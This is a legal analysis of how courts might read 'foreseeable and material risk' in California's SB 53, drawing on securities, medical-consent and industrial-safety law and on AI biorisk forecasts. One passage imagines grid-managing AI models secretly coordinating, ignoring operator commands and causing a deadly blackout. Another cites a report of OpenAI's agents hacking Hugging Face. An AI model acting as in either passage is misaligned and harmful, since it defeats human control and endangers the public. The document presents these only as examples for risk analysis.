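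A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Finding (j) makes it hard for a developer to argue that a reasonable company would not think about hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. The developer would have to consider each risk, but whether its own model poses that risk would depend on evidence about the model. The word "foreseeable" would then exclude few risks of these kinds, and most disputes about them would be over whether the risk is material.

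### Behavior that nobody predicted

The word "foreseeable" mainly excludes catastrophes caused by model behavior that nobody predicted. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly and finds no sign of danger. After release, copies of the model that manage power grids start coordinating through a channel that no researcher had thought of. They ignore their operators' commands and cause a blackout that kills 60 people.

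This is a loss of control, a general category the Legislature named, but nobody foresaw the specific event. The act has no rule for choosing between the general and the specific description. *Cabral* and the airline ruling favor the general one, but even a general description has limits. In *In re September 11 Litigation*, the court discussed a New York case in which gas station attendants had let a customer leave a car's engine running, and the car slid backward and hit someone. The injured person lost because the duty to have engines turned off existed to prevent fires and explosions, not to stop cars from rolling. Similarly, a developer that foresees terrorists misusing its model has not necessarily foreseen the model evading its control.

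The Attorney General could argue that even surprising behavior is foreseeable, since developers know that models behave in unexpected ways and that tests miss things. But this is true of every model, so by that reasoning every frontier model would pose a foreseeable risk of every listed catastrophe. Justice Kroninger, dissenting in part in *Bigbee*, quoted an earlier warning that "virtually every act involves some conceivable danger". A more defensible rule would require some sign of the kind of behavior in question, such as an odd test result, a published experiment or a milder version in an older model.

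Without any prior sign of a danger, the duty to assess catastrophic risks would not cover it, and a company could hardly assess something nobody has thought of. The Legislature seems to have expected surprises, since it justified incident reporting in finding (m) partly by the need to respond if dangerous capabilities "emerge". Once a developer has reported an incident, it can no longer call a repeat unforeseeable. Its rivals may still be able to, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and Cal OES's annual summaries will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

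## What do courts mean by a material risk?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" in SB 53, and neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES seems to have published an interpretation. A developer that can foresee that its model might help someone make a biological weapon would therefore have to decide without official guidance whether that risk is material.

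A judge would probably look to securities law and the law of informed consent, where "material" has long determined what companies must tell investors and what doctors must tell patients. Neither controls the outcome under SB 53. The securities cases concern federal rules, and the consent cases rest partly on patients' trust in their doctors, which has no close equivalent between an AI company and the public. But in all three areas, one side knows about a danger and the other depends on being told.

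### What matters to an investor

The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five people on its ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued, claiming that the companies had left out facts about National's control and the terms of the deal.

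The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder who is choosing how to vote. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important, a test the Supreme Court rejected as "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it need not change anyone's vote.

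The Court worried that under a lower standard, managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". But it also wanted courts to resolve doubts about a fact's importance in favor of the shareholders, partly because management controls what the document contains.

The omitted facts in *TSC* already existed. A future event is harder to judge because it may never happen, and the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with that problem in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). The company Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, while its officers were meeting a possible buyer. Shareholders who sold before the merger became public said the denials had cost them money. Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal.

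The Court refused to draw the line there. It admitted that a fixed rule is easier to follow, but thought one based on any single event would cover too much or too little. It approved an earlier appeals court's test, which balances the "indicated probability" of an event against its "anticipated magnitude". It agreed with Judge Henry Friendly that being bought out in a merger is the most important event that can happen to a small company, because the company ceases to exist. Talks about such a merger can therefore become material early, even though most of them probably fail.

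The Court suggested judging probability by evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. For an AI model, the equivalents might be evaluation results, warnings from the company's safety staff and misuse attempts the company has caught.

NYU Law's summary of *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the test as probability multiplied by magnitude, but the Court wrote only of balancing them. The two methods can give different answers for rare disasters. A one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of 60,000 deaths both come to six expected deaths, so a court that multiplied would have to treat them alike. If the court balanced probability and magnitude instead, it could decide that the second risk is worse, because a city might never recover from 60,000 deaths, or that it is less pressing, because it will almost certainly never happen.

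In 2011 the Court considered whether a risk of side effects can be material if it isn't known to be statistically significant, as Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains. Matrixx Initiatives, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The justices held unanimously that investors could sue over the company's silence even without a statistically significant number of reports, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

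The Court reasoned that medical experts and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors may do the same. It told judges to consider the "source, content, and context" of the reports, as quoted in Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. However, companies do not have to disclose every complaint. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* notes that statistical significance is still relevant.

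AI developers seldom have enough data to reliably estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If a court followed the same approach under SB 53, it could find a risk material based on a few alarming test results from a credible evaluator, even if no one could yet estimate the probability. The developer could not dismiss the results just because the sample was small, but it could argue that they were flukes or that the test was unrealistic.

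### What matters to a patient

In 1959 a 19-year-old FBI clerk had surgery in Washington for back pain. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. His surgeon, William Spence, had not warned him about paralysis. When the clerk sued, Spence testified that paralysis follows about 1% of such operations, which he called "a very slight possibility", and that mentioning it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide the case.

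The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) and left it to a jury to decide whether a 1% risk was serious enough to disclose. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it in deciding whether to have the treatment. A danger's significance depends on how often the injury occurs and how bad it is, and "a very small chance of death or serious disablement may well be significant". The court saw no bright line between significant and insignificant risks.

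It also refused to let the medical profession set the standard. Doctors' customs could serve as evidence, but if custom were decisive, patients would learn only what doctors chose to tell them. By analogy, a frontier developer could point out that none of its rivals treats a danger as material, but their practice would not settle the question.

AI companies might argue that the public would overreact to news of a remote danger, much as Spence worried about frightening patients. The D.C. Circuit let doctors stay silent if the information itself would harm the patient, but not merely because it might lead the patient to refuse treatment. The Supreme Court was equally unsympathetic to this kind of argument in *Basic*, quoting another court's remark that withholding news of uncertain mergers assumes that investors "are nitwits".

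The Supreme Court of California adopted the same test in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), five months after the Washington ruling. Ralph Cobbs had an operation for an ulcer, and his surgeon did not discuss the operation's inherent risks. About 5% of these operations injure the spleen badly enough to require more surgery. Cobbs lost his spleen and later half his stomach. The court held that, for a complicated procedure, a doctor must disclose any known risk of death or serious bodily harm.

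The court made an exception for simple procedures whose dangers are remote and commonly known to be remote. A blood test can in theory kill a patient, but a doctor does not have to mention that risk. A developer could compare a routine model update to a blood test. The comparison is weak for a new frontier model, because few people would call building one a simple procedure, and experts disagree about whether the dangers are remote.

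In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Rena Truman, who declined a Pap smear and died of cervical cancer at 30. Her doctor testified that he had often told her to have the test, but he had never specifically explained the danger of going without it. The court held, by four votes to three, that a jury could find the risk material even though the chance that she had cancer was low, because the possible harm was death. It added that this risk was the main reason the doctor had recommended the test.

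That last point could trouble an AI company. A developer that spends months testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon presumably thinks the danger is worth checking, and would have difficulty claiming afterwards that the subject was too minor to matter. But a clean result from a good test is evidence that the risk is small, just as a clear Pap smear would have been.

Justice Clark, who dissented in *Truman*, predicted that the ruling would make doctors spend most of the day explaining tests instead of treating people. Developers could make a similar complaint if SB 53 required them to analyze every remote possibility.

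The consent cases are unusual in giving percentages. The table below lists five earlier decisions that the D.C. Circuit collected in a footnote, the case containing that footnote, and the court's later decision in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), a dispute over tooth extractions.

| Danger | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Doctor had to disclose |
| Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
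| Loss of hearing | 1% | Doctor had to disclose |
| Paralysis after spinal surgery (*Canterbury*) | About 1% | Left to a jury |
| Perforation of the esophagus | 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 | Doctor not liable |
| Permanent numbness after a tooth extraction (*Henderson*) | No known case in more than 100,000 extractions; temporary numbness at most 1 in 20,000 | No duty to disclose |
| Aplastic anemia, a blood disease | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

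These cases do not set a consistent numerical threshold. One doctor was not liable for failing to disclose a 1.5% chance of losing an eye, while another should have disclosed a 1% chance of losing hearing. Other rules may explain some of these outcomes. The D.C. Circuit also cited the eye case for the rule that doctors need not discuss hazards the patient has already discovered, and the esophagus case for the rule that they need not mention commonly known dangers. Many courts at the time also judged disclosure by medical custom.

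These cases show that judges can call a risk material even when the harm is very unlikely, and that they become more willing to do so as the harm gets worse. But the percentages should not be applied to SB 53. Each is the chance that one patient will be injured in an operation meant to help them, while a catastrophic risk can threaten thousands of people, most of whom will have had no say.

### Three possible readings

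A court could take "material" in SB 53 to mean "more than trivial". The duty to assess catastrophic risks would then cover every foreseeable risk except trivial ones. The act's instruction to construe it liberally supports this reading. The main objection is that the legislature could have used "non-trivial", the term in an Illinois bill of the same period. The Supreme Court also rejected a similarly low standard in *TSC*, although its reasons apply less strongly here. The Court feared that heavy liability would lead managers to disclose too much, but SB 53 caps its civil penalties and lets only the Attorney General seek them.

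A court could instead ask whether a reasonable audience would consider the risk important. This is the usual meaning of "material" in securities and consent law, so a lawyer would probably think of it first. The test requires more than a bare possibility that somebody would care, but the risk itself need not be likely.

The third candidate is to weigh the probability of a catastrophe against its magnitude. In securities law, courts use this weighing to apply the audience test to uncertain events. For example, investors care about an unlikely merger because it would end the company. A court could also do the weighing without imagining an audience, and that approach may suit SB 53 better.

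This weighing would set a low bar for probability, because the severity floor means the magnitude is always high. If early merger talks can be material because they might end a small company, a modest chance of a mass killing should be material too. A developer could answer that the Legislature already accounted for magnitude when it set the severity floor, so using magnitude again to lower the bar for probability would count it twice.

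That answer is somewhat persuasive for harms just above the threshold. But the definition covers everything from 51 serious injuries to millions of deaths, and it would be strange if a court had to ignore that difference. Finding (p) also suggests that the size of the harm matters, because it refers to the "scale" of risks.

Under any of these readings, a need for secrecy should not affect whether a risk is material. Basic argued that merger talks have to stay confidential, and the U.S. Supreme Court replied that confidentiality had nothing to do with whether investors would find the talks significant. A developer worried that disclosure would help attackers can redact the dangerous details, which is better than pretending the risk is immaterial.

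### Who would the audience be?

Under the audience reading, a risk is material if it would matter to someone making a decision, such as an investor deciding whether to buy or sell shares or a patient deciding whether to have an operation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions neither an audience nor a decision, so a court that chose this reading would have to supply both.

A model's users would be a poor audience for judging whether a catastrophic risk is material, although they are the closest match to investors and patients because they can read its transparency report and choose whether to use the model. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails is in no more danger from an AI-assisted epidemic than a neighbor who has never used one. That person could sensibly ignore the danger when choosing a chatbot, which would make a risk to thousands of strangers seem immaterial.

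The general public is a better candidate, since it bears the risk. People can't refuse a dangerous model the way a patient can refuse surgery, but they can press companies to take more care or ask their representatives for stricter laws. The act also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports.

The state has the clearest decisions to make. Legislators must decide whether to regulate further, and Cal OES, which receives summaries of risk assessments about internal use, is an emergency agency. Emergency planners spend much of their time on disasters that probably won't happen this year, so they would care about smaller probabilities than a customer would. Judging materiality by the state's decisions also fits finding (d), which links "material risks" to government action. Developers could fairly object that planners have limited time and might miss plausible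 scenarios if they received too many far-fetched ones.

A court may not need to decide to whom a risk must be material. If it does, a reasonable public official or an informed resident would suit the act's purpose better than a customer.

### Material information or a material risk?

In SB 53's definition, "material" describes the risk itself, whereas securities rules use it to describe information when they forbid misstatements of a "material fact". The D.C. Circuit also discussed when a risk is material, but it meant material to a patient's decision.

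SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk for risk assessments and whistleblower reports as well as for disclosure. A company has to assess a danger before it knows what to disclose, so "material" more naturally means "substantial" here than "worth telling people about". The securities cases fit the act's ban on materially false statements much better, because that ban plainly concerns information.

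The distinction matters most for well-known dangers. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court would not rule that the omitted facts about National's influence were plainly material, because shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors. The Supreme Court of California went further in *Truman* and said that a fact is material only if people do not commonly appreciate it.

If a court applied that rule to SB 53, a developer could argue that the risk of AI-assisted hacking is not material because everyone has heard of it. The best-known dangers, including the three the Legislature named in finding (j), would be the easiest to leave out. This problem does not arise if "material" describes the risk itself, since publicity alone does not make an attack less deadly.

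### What does "material" add to "foreseeable"?

Courts try to interpret a statute so that every word adds to its meaning, so "material" should add something to the rest of SB 53's definition. If it meant only that the harm would be serious, it would repeat the severity floor. If it meant only that the model would play an important part, it would repeat the requirement that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. The rest of the definition mainly leaves open how likely the harm is.

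Under *Bigbee*, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it. In the consent cases, a risk is material if a reasonable person would attach significance to it. These tests are close, so "foreseeable" might seem to cover likelihood already. A developer could therefore argue that "material" must demand a higher probability than *Bigbee* does, because otherwise the Legislature would have had no reason to add the word.

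The Attorney General could reply that the two words mean different things even if the bar for both is low. "Foreseeable" concerns whether a developer could have known about a danger, and "material" concerns how large the danger is. Suppose a new model writes poor code and its developer tests it carefully. Anyone can foresee that criminals might try to use it for a billion-dollar cyberattack, but the risk may be negligible. Conversely, a model with a hidden flaw could pose a very large risk that nobody could have foreseen.

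The D.C. Circuit drew much the same distinction. It noted that a doctor cannot disclose a risk he does not know about, and that whether he should have known about it is a separate issue from the duty to disclose. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court also approved of giving "material" a meaning independent of the rest of the securities rule.

The Attorney General has the stronger argument. "Material" can add meaning by excluding dangers that are foreseeable in kind but too slight in the particular model, so the rule against redundant words does not require a high threshold. The rule also allows "more than trivial", although weighing probability against magnitude fits the text and the case law better. It is only a guide, and a weak one for SB 53, because the drafters seem to have repeated themselves in the exclusion about material contribution.

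## How probable would a catastrophe have to be?

Each reading of "material" implies a different kind of threshold, so the reading chosen determines which risks a developer has to assess. Two hypothetical risks, both foreseeable and arising from conduct on SB 53's list, illustrate the difference.

Risk A is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident that kills 60 people. Risk B is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an incident that kills a million people.

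If a court set the cut-off at a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, only A, the danger to 60 people, would be material. The developer would have to assess it but could ignore the danger to a million people.

If the court used expected deaths instead, it would multiply each risk's yearly probability by its death toll. Risk A comes to 0.006 expected deaths a year and risk B to 1, so with a cut-off of 0.1, only B would be material. This test fits badly with the severity floor, because it would exclude many of the smaller catastrophes that the Legislature included when it lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. An incident that kills 60 people, for example, would count only if its yearly chance were above 1 in 600.

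A court that balanced probability against magnitude, as the U.S. Supreme Court did for mergers, could find A material because of its probability and B because of its size. Dam safety offers a precedent, since guidelines from the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency responsible for dams, cover both the annual probability of failure and the annualized loss of life.

Expected losses must also be measured in a common unit, because SB 53 counts property damage as well as deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the research group GovAI, equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, the act's $1 billion property threshold is equivalent to about 120 deaths, more than twice its casualty threshold.

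### A chance per what?

"One in 1,000" could be the chance per model, per company, per year or over a model's whole life, and SB 53 does not specify which.

Suppose a company runs ten models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 in 100. With a cut-off of 1 in 500, no single model would pose a material risk, but the ten together would. The risk also depends on the period measured, since one such model poses a risk of about 1 in 4,000 over a quarter and about 1 in 100 over ten years.

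The definition's phrase "a frontier model" may cover several models counted together. SB 53's definitions belong to the Business and Professions Code, under which "the singular number includes the plural" (Justia's copy of *Business and Professions Code Section 16*, 2015) unless the context requires otherwise (Justia's copy of *Section 8*, 2012).

Other parts of the act support counting risk both per model and per company. In AGORA's copy of the act, a large developer's transparency report must summarize risks "from the frontier model" that it is deploying, while its reports to Cal OES cover internal use of "its frontier models" together. A court could count risks per model for one duty and per company for the other, but then one definition would have two meanings. Counting all of a company's models together seems better, because otherwise a company could bring each model's risk below the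 material level by replacing one general model with ten specialized ones. Even then, if ten companies had one model each, none of them would be responsible for the combined risk of 1 in 100.

A developer can also divide a risk by scenario. Attacks with 20 pathogens might each have a 1 in 200,000 chance, which together make the chance of a biological attack about 1 in 10,000. Risk managers in older industries usually add such risks up before deciding whether the total is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that AI companies mostly judge them one at a time.

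The same review describes a problem with baselines. Many AI companies measure only the marginal risk of a new model, and some compare it with their own previous model. If each of ten successive models adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, no single release looks important, but the total reaches 1 in 1,000. SB 53's definition does not mention a previous model. It depends on what the developer's activity will contribute to the harm, which seems to call for a comparison with a world in which the developer had no such model.

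### What other industries tolerate

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 uses similar terms, "more than 50 people" and "single incident", but this is probably a coincidence, since the bill's earlier threshold was 100.

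HSE derived its figure from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The limit applies to one major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units one company controls on a site, or a cross-country pipeline. The closest equivalent under SB 53 would be all of one developer's models.

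The number does not transfer directly to AI. HSE warned that it might not be valid even for a burst dam, and said its criteria were guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. The number also covers only deaths, while SB 53 covers serious injuries too.

More importantly, "intolerable" and "material" are different tests. HSE sorts risks into three regions. If a risk is unacceptable, the activity must normally change or stop, whatever its benefits. If a risk is broadly acceptable, regulators usually ask for nothing more. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of some benefit, provided those risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically.

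SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks without forbidding any. HSE expects something close to this for risks in the middle region. The threshold for a material risk should therefore be near the bottom of that region, not at the top. If only intolerable risks were material, developers would not have to assess a danger until it was so great that a British regulator would want the activity stopped.

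*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's now-withdrawn instructions for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites, assumed that the middle region's lower limit is one-hundredth of its upper limit, which would be 1 in 500,000 a year for 50 deaths. HSE also has a verbal test that is closer to "material" than "intolerable" is. It regards a hazard as significant unless the hazard raises no societal concerns and its risk is "extremely low or negligible" compared with the background risks of life.

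The withdrawn guidance also assumed that the tolerable frequency of an accident is inversely proportional to its death toll, so to be tolerable, an accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely. The table applies this rule to risks A and B, although the rule was not designed for a million deaths.

| Cut-off | Risk A: 1 in 10,000 chance of 60 deaths | Risk B: 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a million deaths |
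|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1 in 100,000 a year | Included | Excluded |
| More than 0.1 expected deaths a year | Excluded | Included |
| HSE's upper line, scaled to the death toll | Excluded (line at 1 in 6,000) | Included (line at 1 in 100 million) |
| HSE's lower line, scaled to the death toll | Included (line at 1 in 600,000) | Included (line at 1 in 10 billion) |

Only the lower line includes both risks. Some regulators might want the line to fall even faster because they consider one accident with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. HSE's inspectors had a tool that gave large accidents extra weight, but after researchers questioned the practice, the agency told them to rely on expected deaths.

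Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to catastrophes. HSE treats a one in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. In a country of 340 million people, risk B gives each person about a 1 in 340 million chance of dying in a given year, which falls well below that limit. But HSE also notes that society can care greatly about hazards that pose little danger to any one person.

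The same risk can look small or large depending on the unit used to state it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. At that limit, a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year has about a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 such planes has about a 3% chance. A frontier developer could likewise make its risk look small by stating it per conversation.

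### What forecasters estimate for AI

The most developed public estimates for AI concern epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 0.3% probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

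The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level when the researchers tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that the risk is 1.5%, because experts who had known how soon AI would pass the test might have considered it a weaker sign of danger.

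Safeguards also lowered the estimates. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Risk managers call the danger before safeguards the inherent risk and the danger that remains after them the residual risk. SB 53's definition does not specify which one has to be material.

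These percentages cover the whole world, but SB 53 concerns the risk from a single developer, so they need a rough conversion. If AI accounts for the whole rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, and ten developers share it equally, each developer's share is 0.12% a year, or about 1 in 800. That is six times HSE's intolerable line for 50 deaths. An equal split is unrealistic, though, because one careless company could account for most of the danger.

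*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers with a different method, which combines historical cases with expert judgment. It considers AI that helps an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make pathogens as complex as influenza, and helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, but with high uncertainty.

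The medians don't show how much forecasters disagree. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range.

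Whether a risk is material can depend on which figure in that range is used. Suppose one developer's models account for a hundredth of the total danger. At the upper figure of 1%, the developer's share is 1 in 10,000 a year, or at least 10 expected deaths, which passes both simple cut-offs in the table. At the lower figure, its share is 1 in 2,000,000 a year. If a catastrophe killed 100,000 people, that would be 0.05 expected deaths a year, and the risk would fail both cut-offs.

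Disagreement may be even greater for the worst outcomes. In an earlier tournament, described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biology experts put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3%, about four times the superforecasters' median. The two groups' estimates for human extinction from the same cause differed by a factor of 100. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist on which to base an estimate for loss of control.

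### Evidence in place of a probability

Without a trustworthy probability, a developer or a court has to rely on less direct evidence, most commonly tests of a model's abilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, such tests are most useful for showing that an ability exists, not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. For example, a test might show that a model can explain how to make a virus, but not whether anyone wants to make one.

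Human uplift trials are somewhat more informative, because they measure how much a model helps people do something. Two studies from February 2026 gave very different impressions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and completed other tasks on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

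The laboratory trial would not prove a developer's claim that the danger is immaterial, because so few people finished that the result is imprecise. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. And the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones.

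Parry and colleagues measured how much the trial changed forecasters' minds. Most had expected AI to help much more than it did, but after they learned the result, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory would thus roughly double the estimated risk, perhaps because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught.

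Threat models describe the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps these steps for six kinds of danger without assigning probabilities. Such a map can show that a danger is foreseeable, but it is little help in judging whether the danger is material.

An analyst can also estimate each step. Suppose ten people a year want to cause an epidemic, one in 100 of them finds a workable plan, one in 100 of those makes the pathogen, and one in ten of those spreads it well enough to kill more than 50 people. The yearly chance is then about 1 in 10,000, the same as risk A. If a new model triples the chance of success at each of the three steps, the yearly chance rises 27-fold, to about 1 in 370. Errors multiply too, so if each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low,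 the answer could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

Jackson and colleagues add that most current models of AI risk treat such estimates as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at planning an attack may well be good at giving laboratory advice too, so an analyst who assumes independence may understate the danger.

Near misses and smaller incidents show that parts of a pathway to catastrophe work in practice. If a model has helped someone acquire a dangerous pathogen before police seized it, a developer can no longer treat that step as hypothetical. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the events that attracted attention rather than the most probable or severe ones.

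A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100, there is a 97% chance that three years will pass without one. If it is 1 in 100,000, they are almost certain to pass without one. Three such years therefore barely help to distinguish the two risks, even though one is 1,000 times greater than the other.

Specialist knowledge does not guarantee good judgment in weighing this evidence. Before the laboratory trial ended, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what percentage of participants with AI would finish the core tasks. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The sample was small, so this only weakly suggests that a developer should not rely on its biologists alone.

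### Would a number help?

The main argument for a numeric test is that outsiders could check it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a company that does not state how much risk it accepts still sets a level implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders have trouble scrutinizing that level. A stated number also makes it obvious when the company later accepts more risk. In aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

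When HSE published its views on the risks of nuclear power, it acknowledged that many experts thought such numbers were too uncertain to share with the public. It published them anyway because it believed people should have an accurate account of important industrial risks.

But AI developers cannot specify most of the ways a general-purpose model might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor. When estimates of the same danger differ 200-fold, a numeric cut-off would lead people to argue about which forecaster to use instead of what "material" means. A company could hire a forecaster whose estimates are usually low, and the published figure would look more scientific than a plain statement that the company considers the risk small. Ziosi and colleagues make the related point that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

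The Legislature could reduce this problem by setting a very low cut-off. HSE's lower line for 50 deaths, 1 in 500,000 a year, is one twenty-fifth of the 0.005% that marked the bottom quarter of forecasts in the 2026 survey. Most forecasters would agree that the worldwide risk exceeds a cut-off that low, although they could still disagree about one developer's share. Developers would have to assess some dangers that turn out to be negligible. That seems acceptable when the duty is to assess and disclose, but such a low cut-off would be a poor rule for deciding which models to ban.

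Some specialists read the act as if a low probability were enough. Jackson and colleagues describe catastrophic risks under SB 53 as ones that "could plausibly contribute" to events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute does not use those words, and a danger can be plausible without being material, so neither a developer nor the Attorney General could rely on that paraphrase.

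Courts interpreting the act as it stands are unlikely to set a numerical threshold, since they have refused to draw bright lines for investors and patients. They could still ask how a developer dealt with conflicting estimates. Suppose a developer has two equally credible estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20,000. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, because the higher estimate accounts for nearly all of the sum. Their geometric mean, which gives less weight to extremes, is about 1 in 1,400. Under either method, a developer that reported only the lower estimate would understate the risk by a factor of at least 14.

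## Which disclosure duties depend on whether a risk qualifies?

A large developer must publish a framework and transparency reports even if it concludes that no danger from its models is likely enough to be material. Those duties depend on computing power, revenue and the release of a model. The developer's conclusion changes only what the documents contain. Incident reporting depends instead on an event. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold.

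### Documents that a large developer must publish anyway

In AGORA's copy of the act, a framework has to cover ten topics. The act mentions catastrophic risk in four of them (capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and internal use) but not in others, such as internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights.

A one-page statement that a company's models pose no catastrophic risk would almost certainly not be enough, because the framework must describe how the company reaches such conclusions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the disclosures as covering "whether and how" developers deal with these risks, which suggests that a developer might be able to say it does not use outside assessors. It probably could not say that it does not assess catastrophic risk, since the act defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess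 and mitigate such risks. It is less clear how much detail a framework needs, and *Trust but Verify* lists this among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means letting outsiders use, copy or modify the model, or build it into other software. Giving the model to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that uses a powerful model only internally therefore doesn't have to publish a report for it.

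A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model and "the results of those assessments". On the better reading, a company that tests whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, and decides that the risk is immaterial, must still report the test and its result. The company might argue that it never assessed a *catastrophic* risk and has nothing to summarize, but a cancer screening is still a cancer test when it finds no cancer. The company's reading would also leave the public unable to judge the assessments that cleared a model, because only those that found a catastrophic risk would be reported.

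This duty covers only the assessments a company makes under its own framework. If the framework requires a full biological assessment only for models above a certain level of ability, the company may have no such assessment to summarize in its report on a model below that level.

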